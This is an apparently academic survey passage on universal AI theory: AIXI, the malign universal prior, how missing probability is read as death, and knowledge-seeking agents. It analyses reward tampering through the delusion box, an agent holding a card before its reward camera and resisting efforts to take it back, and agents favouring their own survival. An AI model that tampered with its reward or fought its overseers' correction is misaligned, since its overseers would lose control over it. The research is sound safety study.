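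Wyeth supports that premise by quoting a comparison by Wei Dai. A program for the users' real situation must contain the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the universe and a pointer to where the users make their observations. The rival program may contain the same laws, the starting conditions of the simulators' universe and a pointer to one of their simulations. It doesn't have to describe the simulators or their plans, since these develop as the program runs. The real lengths are unknown, but suppose for illustration that the laws take 300 bits in both programs, and the rest takes 400 bits in the true one and 390 in the rival. The rival is then 10 bits shorter, which gives it 1,024 times the weight. Wyeth suggests that the rival could save bits on its pointer, because simulators would care only about decision makers, while a plain description of the universe has to specify that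 the data come from a robot's sensors and not from the inside of a star.

Wyeth used to reply that there is no attack, because people who use a good prior should trust it even if it implies that they are probably in a simulation. Wyeth gave up this reply because people know that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of it, and a universal prior leaves this out. Under a universal prior, it is a remarkable coincidence that the data come from a robot or a brain, so the prior may give too much weight to hypotheses in which someone has taken a special interest in the observer.

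*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects to the third premise on the grounds that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. A reply in the same discussion is that they need only a more efficient method that predicts well enough, and that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. It remains open whether the difference could be large enough in this case.

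The bound on a predictor's total errors may not protect the user, because it limits the number of errors but not their importance. A single error at the decisive moment would be compatible with it. Programs that predict interference at an important moment drop out if that moment passes without it, but Dai argues that the simulators can keep starting new simulations that interfere later. Wyeth expects their influence to fade eventually, because moments that a short program can single out become rare, but accepts that this could take many years. One commenter on Wyeth's post adds that the simulators could make false predictions about actions that the user is unlikely to choose. For an agent like AIXI, such predictions might never be tested, just as the threat in a dogmatic prior is never tested.

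Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe has to be simple and that life must appear in it fairly early, because pointing to a very late time takes extra bits. The simulators also need spare computing power and a strong desire to use it this way, and they may have to coordinate with others who have different aims. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, which seems reasonable, since the argument depends on all of these conditions holding at once. Still, nobody has calculated the weights on either side, so even finding a natural machine would not resolve this worry.

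### What to do with missing probability

After fixing the universal machine, a designer must still choose how to interpret the probability lost when programs stop printing percepts. This choice can change what the agent does.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities of the next percept fall short of 1, as the probability of the agent's death. An agent that receives no percept never acts again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives reward 0 forever. When rewards can't be negative, the standard definition of value therefore treats death as the worst possible outcome, even though it doesn't explicitly assign death a reward of 0.

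The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. Subtracting the same number from every reward normally changes none of an agent's decisions, but death keeps its value of 0 when the other rewards shift. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to cause it if another action is worth more than 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and death is the best possible outcome. An agent that preferred earning 0.5 per step to death would now get −0.5 per step and prefer death. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would end its own operation once it could. They add that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

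Surviving can also make an agent underestimate its risk of death. Suppose one environment carries a 10 per cent chance of death at every step, while another produces the same percepts but is safe. The risky environment gives each percept only 0.9 times the probability that the safe one does, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.9. After 44 steps, these odds have fallen by a factor of about 100, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, for as long as AIXI survives in a computable environment, its estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the real risk. This doesn't apply to paths it avoids, so if AIXI never steps off a cliff, it may go on believing that the fall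 would kill it.

The designer can instead remove the missing probability by normalisation, which divides the probability of each percept by the total for all percepts:

normalised ν(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) / the sum of ν(e′ | h, a) over all percepts e′

The probabilities then add up to 1 and the agent never expects to die. Solomonoff used this method for prediction. Neth notes a drawback: a program can no longer approximate the universal mixture from below. It can only produce estimates that converge to the right value, and an estimate may be worse than the one before it.

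Normalisation also involves choosing whether to normalise environments before or after averaging them. Suppose environments A and B have equal weight. A always shows a light. B shows darkness with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces nothing. Their average gives light a probability of 1/2 and darkness 1/4, with 1/4 missing. Normalising this average gives light a probability of 2/3, whereas normalising A and B before averaging gives it 1/2.

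Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose a different interpretation. When a program stops printing, the program may have failed as a predictor, and the world may not be about to end. The history will continue, but the program doesn't specify how. On this view, the missing probability represents total ignorance, and each environment corresponds to a set of probability distributions, one for every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is reward 0 forever, and the policy has the same value as if the missing probability meant death.

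### The perilous environment

An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how much depends on the interpretation. At each step, the agent chooses a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky action. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise no percept arrives and the interaction ends. Step t has discount weight (1/2)ᵗ, so the weights add up to 1. Always choosing the safe action is worth

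1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

If the missing probability means death, an agent that always takes the risky action receives its reward at step t only if it has survived t risks, which has probability (1/2)ᵗ. The policy is therefore worth

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so the agent should play safe.

Now normalise. Only one percept can follow the risky action, the one with reward 2, and its probability is 1/2. The total for all percepts is also 1/2, and dividing one by the other gives 1. The agent now expects to receive 2 at every step, so the risky policy is worth

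2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

which is twice as much as playing safe. The environment's program is the same in both calculations.

Under the ignorance interpretation, the answer depends on which rewards are possible. If 0 is among them, the risky policy is again worth 2/3. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. The expected reward at step t is then 2 × (1/2)ᵗ + 1 × (1 − (1/2)ᵗ) = 1 + (1/2)ᵗ. The weighted sum over all steps is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent should take the risk.

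Subtracting 2 from every reward, including those in the list of possible rewards, brings out another difference. The safe policy is then worth −1.

| Interpretation | Value of risky policy, original rewards (safe = 1) | Value of risky policy, rewards lowered by 2 (safe = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 0 |
| Normalisation | 2 | 0 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | −2/3 |

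Only the death interpretation changes the agent's choice when the rewards shift. The agent used to play safe but now takes the risk, because death is worth 0 and continuing safely is worth −1. In the other rows, the values of the risky and safe policies both fall by exactly 2, so their ranking stays the same. But the ignorance interpretation depends oddly on which rewards are listed as possible. Adding a reward of 0 to the list makes the agent play safe, even if the environment never gives that reward.

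Experience can't show which interpretation is right. Any percept the agent receives in this environment is the one that all the interpretations led it to expect, and if no percept arrives, the agent cannot learn from that. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They also accept that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that it may be worth looking for a better justified form of normalisation.

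Normalising the mixture also affects which dogmas work. A designer could threaten the agent using only missing probability, with an environment that copies the ordinary mixture while the agent follows π and stops sending percepts once the agent deviates. If missing probability means death, this threat is as effective as hell. Normalising the whole mixture removes the threat, because after a deviation only the ordinary mixture still assigns any probability to percepts, and normalisation scales its total back up to 1. Leike and Hutter's original version still works after normalisation because its hell keeps sending percepts, each with a reward of 0.

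## Whether accurate explanation is only a means to reward

AIXI uses its prior only to estimate how much reward each policy will bring, whatever universal prior it is given. With a good prior, its beliefs may become very accurate. Whether AIXI would give up any reward to make them more accurate is a separate question.

AIXI's preference for simplicity affects its beliefs but not its goals. Suppose it can spend its life either in a room with a steady light, earning a reward of 0.5 per step, or in a room with a randomly flickering light, earning 0.6. It chooses the flickering room, although the percepts there take far more bits to describe. Updating on evidence is not a goal either. Bayes' rule fixes the posterior weights, and AIXI has no action that would let it disregard a percept. It does choose which evidence to gather, but it bases that choice on expected reward.

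Wyeth and Hutter show how far an agent's beliefs can be separated from its goal by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the whole history while keeping the mixture. Given the same history, an agent built to see as many red lights as possible then has the same beliefs as one built to see none.

### Two doors and a cupboard

An example shows what evidence is worth to AIXI. It has ten steps left and faces two doors. Behind one door it will receive a reward of 1 per step, and behind the other it will receive nothing. It can't come back out of either. A closed cupboard holds a lamp that is red in environment A and blue in environment B. AIXI considers A and B equally likely. Opening the cupboard takes one step and gives no reward.

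Suppose that the left door gives reward in A and the right door gives reward in B. If AIXI goes straight through a door, it has an even chance of earning 10 or 0, so its expected reward is 5. If it opens the cupboard first, it can spend the remaining nine steps behind the rewarding door and earn 9, so AIXI opens the cupboard.

Now suppose that the left door gives the reward in both environments. AIXI is just as uncertain about the lamp as before, but going straight through the left door yields 10, while opening the cupboard first yields only 9, so AIXI goes straight through the door and never learns the colour.

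When the lamp shows which door pays, AIXI would spend up to four steps on finding out. More generally, if n steps remain and the likelier environment has probability p, a one-step test is worth making when

n − 1 > p × n

With ten steps left, AIXI stops testing once it is 90 per cent sure, and with 1,000 steps left it stops at 99.9 per cent. A long-lived AIXI therefore has good reason to be very accurate about anything that affects its reward. But when the left door always gives the reward, AIXI would not give up even a thousandth of a reward to learn the colour.

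AIXI's actual mixture always contains some programs in which the colour matters. If AIXI gives probability q to programs in which the colour shows which door pays, and otherwise expects the left door to pay, going straight through the left door is worth 10 − 5q. It opens the cupboard only if q is above 20 per cent.

AIXI gains much of its knowledge without giving up any reward. If the lamp hung behind the left door, AIXI would see it at every step and soon predict it well, because on-policy convergence applies to all its percepts, not only to rewards.

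### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents that can change their own percepts. In their setup, a device called a delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the world and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but an agent like AIXI can program it to replace every reward with 1.

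Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum at every step in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This happens by the time P passes two thirds if r̄ is 0.5, and by the time P passes 91 per cent if r̄ is 0.9.

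The argument assumes that the outside world cannot read the program the agent sends to the box, and that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as necessary. AIXI can stop exploring, so it may not meet the second assumption. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs.

A reward maximiser that uses the box can still see the world, because it needs to overwrite only the reward. Two other agents in the paper use the box to replace their observations, so they stop seeing the world. One has a goal defined by its observations, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. If the box can fake the required observations in three steps and achieving the goal in the world takes ten, this agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128.

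The other agent earns 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation, so it programs the box to produce something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts that. Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions therefore gives it a reason to stop observing the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that none of these three agents is inherently interested in its environment. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is knowledge gained, has no lasting reason to use the box.

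Knowledge of the world regains some value if the agent can die. In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which a reward maximiser either keeps its program or turns into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets its own reward to 0. Because the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, only a change to the agent's program can reduce its reward. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive, and it has reason to understand whatever might overwrite its program. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off because, to learn about threats, it has to let in observations that it may fail to predict.

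Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* attributes the problem to utility functions defined on the agent's inputs. Hibbard would instead define utility on the agent's model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by faking its inputs. This works only if the model is accurate, but he replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Such an agent therefore needs an accurate model to pursue its goal at all, although accuracy is still not the goal. The proposal does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI's utility is the reward it receives.

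### Intervening in the provision of reward

Ring and Orseau built the shortcut into the environment. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent has reason to look for a shortcut in any environment, because it can't tell a message about its goal from what the message refers to. Cohen explains a thought experiment from the paper in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

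Two explanations of the agent's reward fit everything it has seen. The reward may be the number on the box or whatever number is in front of the camera. As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, the agent's observations can't make one explanation more likely relative to the other. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it has found a way to earn the maximum without improving the world, and it has a reason to stop anyone from taking the card away.

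The agent risks little reward by running the test. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step, has 1,000 steps left and gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1 per cent. Holding up the card loses it at most 0.6. If the camera explanation is correct, the agent gains an extra 0.4 at each of the other 999 steps, so the expected gain is about 4. AIXI opened the cupboard because of the same calculation.

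The paper's conclusion depends on six assumptions. One, which Cohen quotes in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a person does. AIXI satisfies this trivially, since its mixture contains every computable environment. For the card to lead to disaster, the agent's prior must also not favour the box too heavily over the camera, the agent must expect to lose little by running the test, and it must be able to keep control of the camera when people try to take it back.

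Critics object that a trained agent does not necessarily aim at reward. An agent trained on chess may simply try to win, even though its designers used reward to train it. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that repeatedly meets unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. This reply is good but incomplete, because such an agent could treat the score as evidence of what counts as winning and still not seek points from a hacked scoreboard. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

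A reader raised a different objection in a comment on the announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety organisation founded to study AIXI and its variants. The reader accepted the result for AIXI but asked why anyone should find it surprising. People give rewards to signal the behaviour they want, but the problem AIXI solves doesn't require reward to be a good signal of anything. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx compares reward with perception, treating a reward as evidence about value in the way that an image on the retina is evidence about distance. Someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion can discount it, and an agent that treated reward as evidence could likewise discount a reward it had manufactured. To do so, it would need an accurate explanation of where its rewards came from, which AIXI would instead use to manufacture more of them.

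Better knowledge can make a reward maximiser more dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly specified objective, are harmless. However, they argue that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once the agent is capable enough and its environment is complex.

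### A universal agent without a model of the world

If accurate beliefs are only a means to reward, an agent might be able to do without most of them. Kim and Lee designed such an agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), which has no model of its environment and predicts only its own returns. A return is the discounted reward over the next H steps, scaled between 0 and 1 and rounded down to one of M levels.

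For each available action, AIQI calculates the probability of each level of return if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. The average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities, is the action's estimated value:

estimated value of a = the sum, over all levels z, of z × ψ(z | h, a)

AIQI acts at random with a small probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The predictor ψ is a Bayesian mixture like ξ, but its members are return-predicting rules rather than environments.

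AIQI can compute the return from a step only after it has received H rewards. Kim and Lee therefore write a return into the history only once every N steps, where N is at least H. By the time AIQI has to predict the next return, it has all the rewards it needs to compute the earlier ones. This takes N predictors, used in rotation.

AIQI estimates the returns from its current behaviour and takes whichever action looks best, without simulating the future or comparing plans. Each such choice can change the behaviour whose returns it estimates from then on. Any percept can change AIXI's weights, whereas AIQI's weights change only in response to returns. AIQI uses observations to help predict returns, but a rule loses no weight for failing to predict the observations themselves.

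Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε, some settings of AIQI ensure that its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value, with probability 1, in every environment of its class. AIXI cannot guarantee this for any margin below 1/4. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, suitable settings are 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps, 104 predictors and an average of one random action per 1,000 steps.

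The proof first uses a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which also underlies on-policy convergence, to show that the estimated returns approach the true ones. The random actions ensure that this also holds for actions AIQI rarely chooses. Once the estimates are accurate, AIQI can gain very little by changing any single action. A longer plan is a series of such changes, so AIQI can gain at most the discounted sum of these small amounts over the next L steps, plus γ^L for everything after that. A large enough N allows a large L, which makes γ^L small.

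Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's value in the mixture ξ ends up within ε of the highest possible value from the same history. AIXI is optimal in the sense that it attains this highest value, and AIQI eventually comes close to it without ever considering ξ. The theorem does not limit how long this takes and, like other asymptotic results, does not count rewards that a trap has already made unreachable.

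Both results require a "grain of truth", meaning ψ must give some weight to the rule that correctly describes AIQI's own returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on ψ, so ψ has to contain a correct description of an agent that uses ψ. AIXI's prior only has to include the environment. Kim and Lee meet the requirement for AIQI with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

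AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from another policy's behaviour, as Kim and Lee show with an environment made up of short episodes. In a three-step episode that pays only at the end, pressing button 1 three times earns 1, starting with button 1 and then pressing anything else earns 0, and starting with another button earns 0.3. Suppose the record comes from an older policy that, after starting with button 1, pressed it twice more only 15 per cent of the time. Starting with button 1 therefore earned 0.15 on average, so AIQI prefers another button. An agent with a model could learn from the same record that three presses of button 1 always earn 1, and press it three times. A model lets an agent combine pieces of experience into behaviour that the record seldom or never contains.

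Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, against MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI from 2011. Both use context tree weighting, a fast way to average over many models with limited memory. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a four-by-four grid. Over eight runs of each task, AIQI-CTW did better for the same computing time. It saved time by not searching, while MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 200 futures for each decision in the two games and 40 on the grid. AIQI-CTW also ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. With far more computing, MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally. These experiments show that an agent without a model can need less computing, but not that it learns more from the same experience.

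Kim and Lee conclude that asymptotic optimality does not require "an explicit world model", but AIQI may still need some knowledge of the world. When the lamp shows which door gives the reward, AIQI has to learn that a high return follows choosing left when the lamp is red or right when it is blue. A program in its mixture might even predict the return by simulating the doors. When the left door always gives the reward, AIQI has no use for the lamp and never forms a belief about it, whereas AIXI assigns a probability to each colour even if it never looks.

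AIQI also predicts returns for only one reward. If a designer replaced that reward with another function of the observations, AIXI could keep its beliefs and make a new plan, but AIQI would have to learn new values. An agent with one fixed reward and unlimited time therefore does not need an explicit account of the world. Such an account becomes useful when an agent has to learn from others or change its goal.

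### Whether universal agents are curious after all

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents have a drive towards knowledge and control that doesn't come from reward. Their argument is about Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture of environments and a second mixture, ζ, which predicts its own actions. It takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as ζ predicts. Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal if it also explores at random.

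Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, in bits of information that its actions carry about what happens next. In a room where eight actions have eight distinguishable results, it is 3 bits. In a room where every action has the same result, it is 0. Hayashi and Takahashi have the agent choose the action a that maximises

value of a − λ × ln(π*(a) / ζ(a))

where π* is the optimal policy and λ is the weight of the added term. The average of this logarithm over the actions of π* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ζ is from π*. They then derive the equation

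variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence of ζ from π*

As Self-AIXI learns to act optimally, the divergence shrinks to zero and the variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that it would seek power even when doing so brought no immediate gain in reward.

The derivation does not support this. The term is an addition to the agent, since setting λ = 0 gives the original Self-AIXI. It also disappears once ζ matches π*, whereas a preference for control would last. Most importantly, the rule contains the divergence but not the empowerment. Reducing the divergence makes variational empowerment a better approximation to the agent's actual empowerment, but does not give the agent more control.

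In Hayashi and Takahashi's example, an agent can enter a region with many possible actions or one with few, and both give the same short-term reward. They expect an empowerment-seeking agent to enter the region with many. But if ζ already matches π* in both regions, the added term is zero in both, so only a difference in later reward could make the agent prefer one, as with AIXI.

The direction in which the term pushes the agent is unclear, because the paper's appendix treats λ as positive in one place and negative in another. Suppose π* takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, while ζ gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If λ is positive, the rule subtracts 1.10λ from the value of the action that π* favours and adds 1.95λ to the other, which pulls the agent towards its existing habits.

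The case for curiosity relies on a similar rewriting. Hayashi and Takahashi convert the values of actions into probabilities, with better actions more probable, and relate AIXI's choices to minimising free energy, a quantity that includes prediction error. But one can do this with any agent's values, even those of an agent that never benefits from information. A curious agent would give up some reward for information even when that information could not increase its later reward. If AIXI valued the lamp's colour for its own sake at more than one unit of reward, it would open the cupboard even when the left door always gives the reward, and it does not.

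Hayashi and Takahashi may still be right about much of the behaviour. Control and information are useful for obtaining many kinds of reward, so a reward maximiser will often seek both as means. A designer could also add empowerment itself to the agent's utility, which would make it a real preference. In Self-AIXI, though, the empowerment term is a by-product of how Hayashi and Takahashi set up the derivation.

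### Prediction and explanation

AIXI might still explain its world, even if only for the sake of reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to interpret a mixture of programs. One is to take each program literally, as a hypothesis about how the percepts arise, and to allow that one of the programs may be true. The other is to treat the mixture as an effective way to pool predictions, without assuming that any of the programs is true.

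Taken literally, the mixture contains a vast number of explanations, and AIXI never has to choose among them. One program might calculate the positions of the planets from gravity, while another uses a system of circles that gives the same positions to every decimal place forever. The mixture adds their weights, and because both programs predict the same percepts after every action, none of AIXI's decisions depends on which is right. The difference would still matter to an astronomer who wanted to know why the planets move.

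Someone who asks for an explanation often wants to know what would happen if things were done differently. AIXI can answer any such question about its own actions, because its mixture assigns probabilities to percepts after any series of actions. However, these answers are certain to become accurate only for the policy AIXI follows. AIQI can answer only in terms of returns, which it can estimate for each action without representing what the action would lead to.

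## Agents that want knowledge for itself

AIXI would open a cupboard to see the colour of the lamp inside only if the colour might affect its reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau studied a universal agent that would open it just to see the lamp. He did so partly because a reward maximiser depends on a "teacher" who decides what to reward, whereas his agent needs no teacher. He placed it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor, which never acts.

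### Three ways to reward learning

The agent keeps AIXI's mixture and planning method, but its formula for the value of a policy uses a utility uₜ, which the agent calculates from its own history, instead of the reward rₜ. There are three standard choices for the utility of a percept e. The formulas below omit the history and the latest action, and w(ν) is the weight of environment ν just before the percept arrives.

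| Agent | Utility of percept e | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | minus the sum of ξ(e)² over all percepts |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e) | the entropy of ξ's prediction |
| Information gain | Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e) | the sum of w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ) over all environments |

Entropy, written Ent, measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when there are two equally likely outcomes. The Shannon agent is named after Claude Shannon, who introduced this measure.

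The square and Shannon agents seek percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability. A percept with probability 1/2 gives the square agent a utility of −0.5 and the Shannon agent 1 bit, while one with probability 1/1,024 gives them about −0.001 and 10 bits. The square agent's utility cannot exceed 0, but the Shannon agent's has no upper limit, so extremely rare events attract the Shannon agent far more strongly.

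The third agent values a percept by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. A percept can also increase that uncertainty. Suppose the agent gives environment A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, which is an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. A red light has probability 1/9 in A and 1 in B. If the light turns red, A and B become equally likely, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit and the agent's utility is −0.53. But red has a probability of only 0.2, and any other colour would rule out B, leaving no uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 0.47 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.27 bits. Expected information gain is never negative, so the agent has no reason to avoid evidence that might increase its uncertainty.

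### Why information gain measures disagreement

The last entry in the table follows from Bayes' rule in a few steps. The expected gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the percept. Written out, with sums over percepts e and environments ν, it is

Σ(e) Σ(ν) ξ(e) × w(ν | e) × log₂ w(ν | e) − Σ(ν) w(ν) × log₂ w(ν)

Bayes' rule makes ξ(e) × w(ν | e) equal to w(ν) × ν(e), which simplifies the first part. The second part can take the same form, because the probabilities ν(e) add up to 1 and multiplying by their sum changes nothing. The two parts then combine into

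Σ(ν) w(ν) × Σ(e) ν(e) × log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

By Bayes' rule again, the ratio in brackets is ν(e)/ξ(e), so the expected gain is

Σ(ν) w(ν) × Σ(e) ν(e) × log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)] = Σ(ν) w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν ‖ ξ) measures how far the prediction of the mixture ξ is from that of environment ν. An experiment is therefore worth doing if environments with substantial weight assign different probabilities to its outcomes. If all environments assign the same probabilities, the mixture does too, so every ratio ν/ξ is 1 and the expected gain is 0.

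A faulty lamp shows how the Shannon agent differs. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and the lamp is red with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The mixture gives red a probability of one half, so looking at the lamp is worth 1 bit to the Shannon agent. The expected information gain is only 0.53 bits, because even an agent that knew which environment it was in would remain unsure of the colour. That remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the two amounts add up to the Shannon agent's 1 bit. In general,

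entropy of ξ's prediction = expected information gain + average entropy of the environments' own predictions

If every environment in the class is deterministic, the last term is zero and, as Leike notes, the Shannon agent and the information-gain agent have the same value function. The Shannon agent therefore works as a knowledge seeker only in such classes.

### Hooked on noise

If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, every surviving environment gives heads a probability of one half, and so does the mixture. Each toss gives the Shannon agent a utility of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and this never declines with further tosses. The information gain is log₂ 1 = 0 from the start. The square agent also favours tossing the coin, since a toss gives it a utility of −0.5 and a fully predictable percept gives it −1.

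This can stop an agent from learning things it could easily learn. Suppose it has ten steps left. It can toss the coin at any step, or it can spend one step walking to the cupboard, which gives it no information, and another opening it, which reveals whether the agent is in A or B. Tossing the coin ten times is worth 10 bits to the Shannon agent. Visiting the cupboard and then tossing the coin for the remaining eight steps is worth 9, so the Shannon agent leaves the cupboard closed. The information-gain agent gets 1 bit from the cupboard and nothing from the coin, so it goes to the cupboard.

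The more unpredictable a source of noise is, the more reason the Shannon agent has to keep watching it. A screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random is worth 10 bits per step to this agent. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the AI safety institute MIRI, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He added that one could well regard this as self-delusion, which is in tension with his and Ring's earlier claim that a knowledge seeker has no lasting reason to use a delusion box.

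Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the information-gain agent to solve this problem and showed that it does not treat noise as information. Their class of environments includes every stochastic environment that a program can describe. This matters because what counts as noise depends on the hypotheses available. Suppose an agent's prior contains no fair coin but does contain 1,024 equally weighted environments, each with a different fixed sequence for the next ten tosses. The mixture still gives heads a probability of one half on each toss, but each toss now rules out half of the remaining sequences and so yields one bit of information. AIXI would make the same choices with this prior as with one containing only a fair coin, because it uses only the mixture's predictions. The information-gain agent's choices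 also depend on how the prior divides those predictions among hypotheses.

Missing probability can mislead the Shannon agent even without noise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two equally likely environments and two actions. After the first action, one environment sends the percept 0 with probability 0.1 and the other sends 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise no percept comes. After the second action, both send 0 with probability 0.5. Only the first action can distinguish the environments, but the formula for expected surprise gives

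first action: 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits

second action: 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits

so the agent chooses the action that teaches it nothing. Normalising the mixture corrects the ranking, because the first action is then worth 1 bit and the second 0. The correction has a price if missing probability means death. The normalised agent takes a 90 per cent risk of ending its own history for the sake of one bit, and does not count it as a risk at all.

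### Why a knowledge seeker keeps exploring

Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, proved that the Shannon and square agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. Optimality here is measured by the agent's own utility, so an optimal agent may earn no reward.

AIXI fails the corresponding test for reward, as does every other deterministic policy under a computable discount function. A knowledge-seeking agent can pass because there is only a finite amount of knowledge to gain. In a deterministic environment, a Shannon agent's total surprise over its life equals −log₂ of the probability that ξ assigned to its whole history. That probability never falls below w(μ), or 2^(−K(μ)), so an agent in an environment with a 1,000-bit program can collect at most 1,000 bits of surprise along the path it takes.

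The rest of the argument is simplest for a bounded horizon. As the mixture learns to predict the agent's own path, the agent comes to expect almost no surprise there. But it has chosen the policy with the greatest expected surprise, and the true environment still has a weight of at least w(μ). If another policy would yield one more bit of surprise in the true environment, the agent would expect at least w(μ) bits from it. Once the agent expects less than that from its own path, it has to try the other policy. Eventually, the agent has little left to learn from any policy.

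AIXI has no such pressure to explore, because a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 keeps giving it. In the two-lever example, an AIXI with γ = 0.99 never tested the new lever when the good case took seven more bits to describe than the bad one. The odds of the good case were then 1 to 128, so the agent's uncertainty about the lever was about 0.07 bits. A knowledge seeker expects 0 bits from the old lever once it is predictable, so 0.07 bits is enough to make it pull the new one. In the MIRI interview, Orseau described this as unifying epistemic and instrumental rationality.

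The simplicity prior still leads the agent to examine plausible doubts before far-fetched ones. A test between two equally simple hypotheses is worth 1 bit, compared with 0.07 bits for the lever.

### Learning about actions not taken

The information-gain agent has a stronger guarantee, which also holds in environments that involve chance. Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI learns to predict only the consequences of following its own policy.

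The formula for expected gain shows why. Every term in the sum is at least 0, so for any plan

expected gain of the plan ≥ w(μ | h) × KL(μ ‖ ξ)

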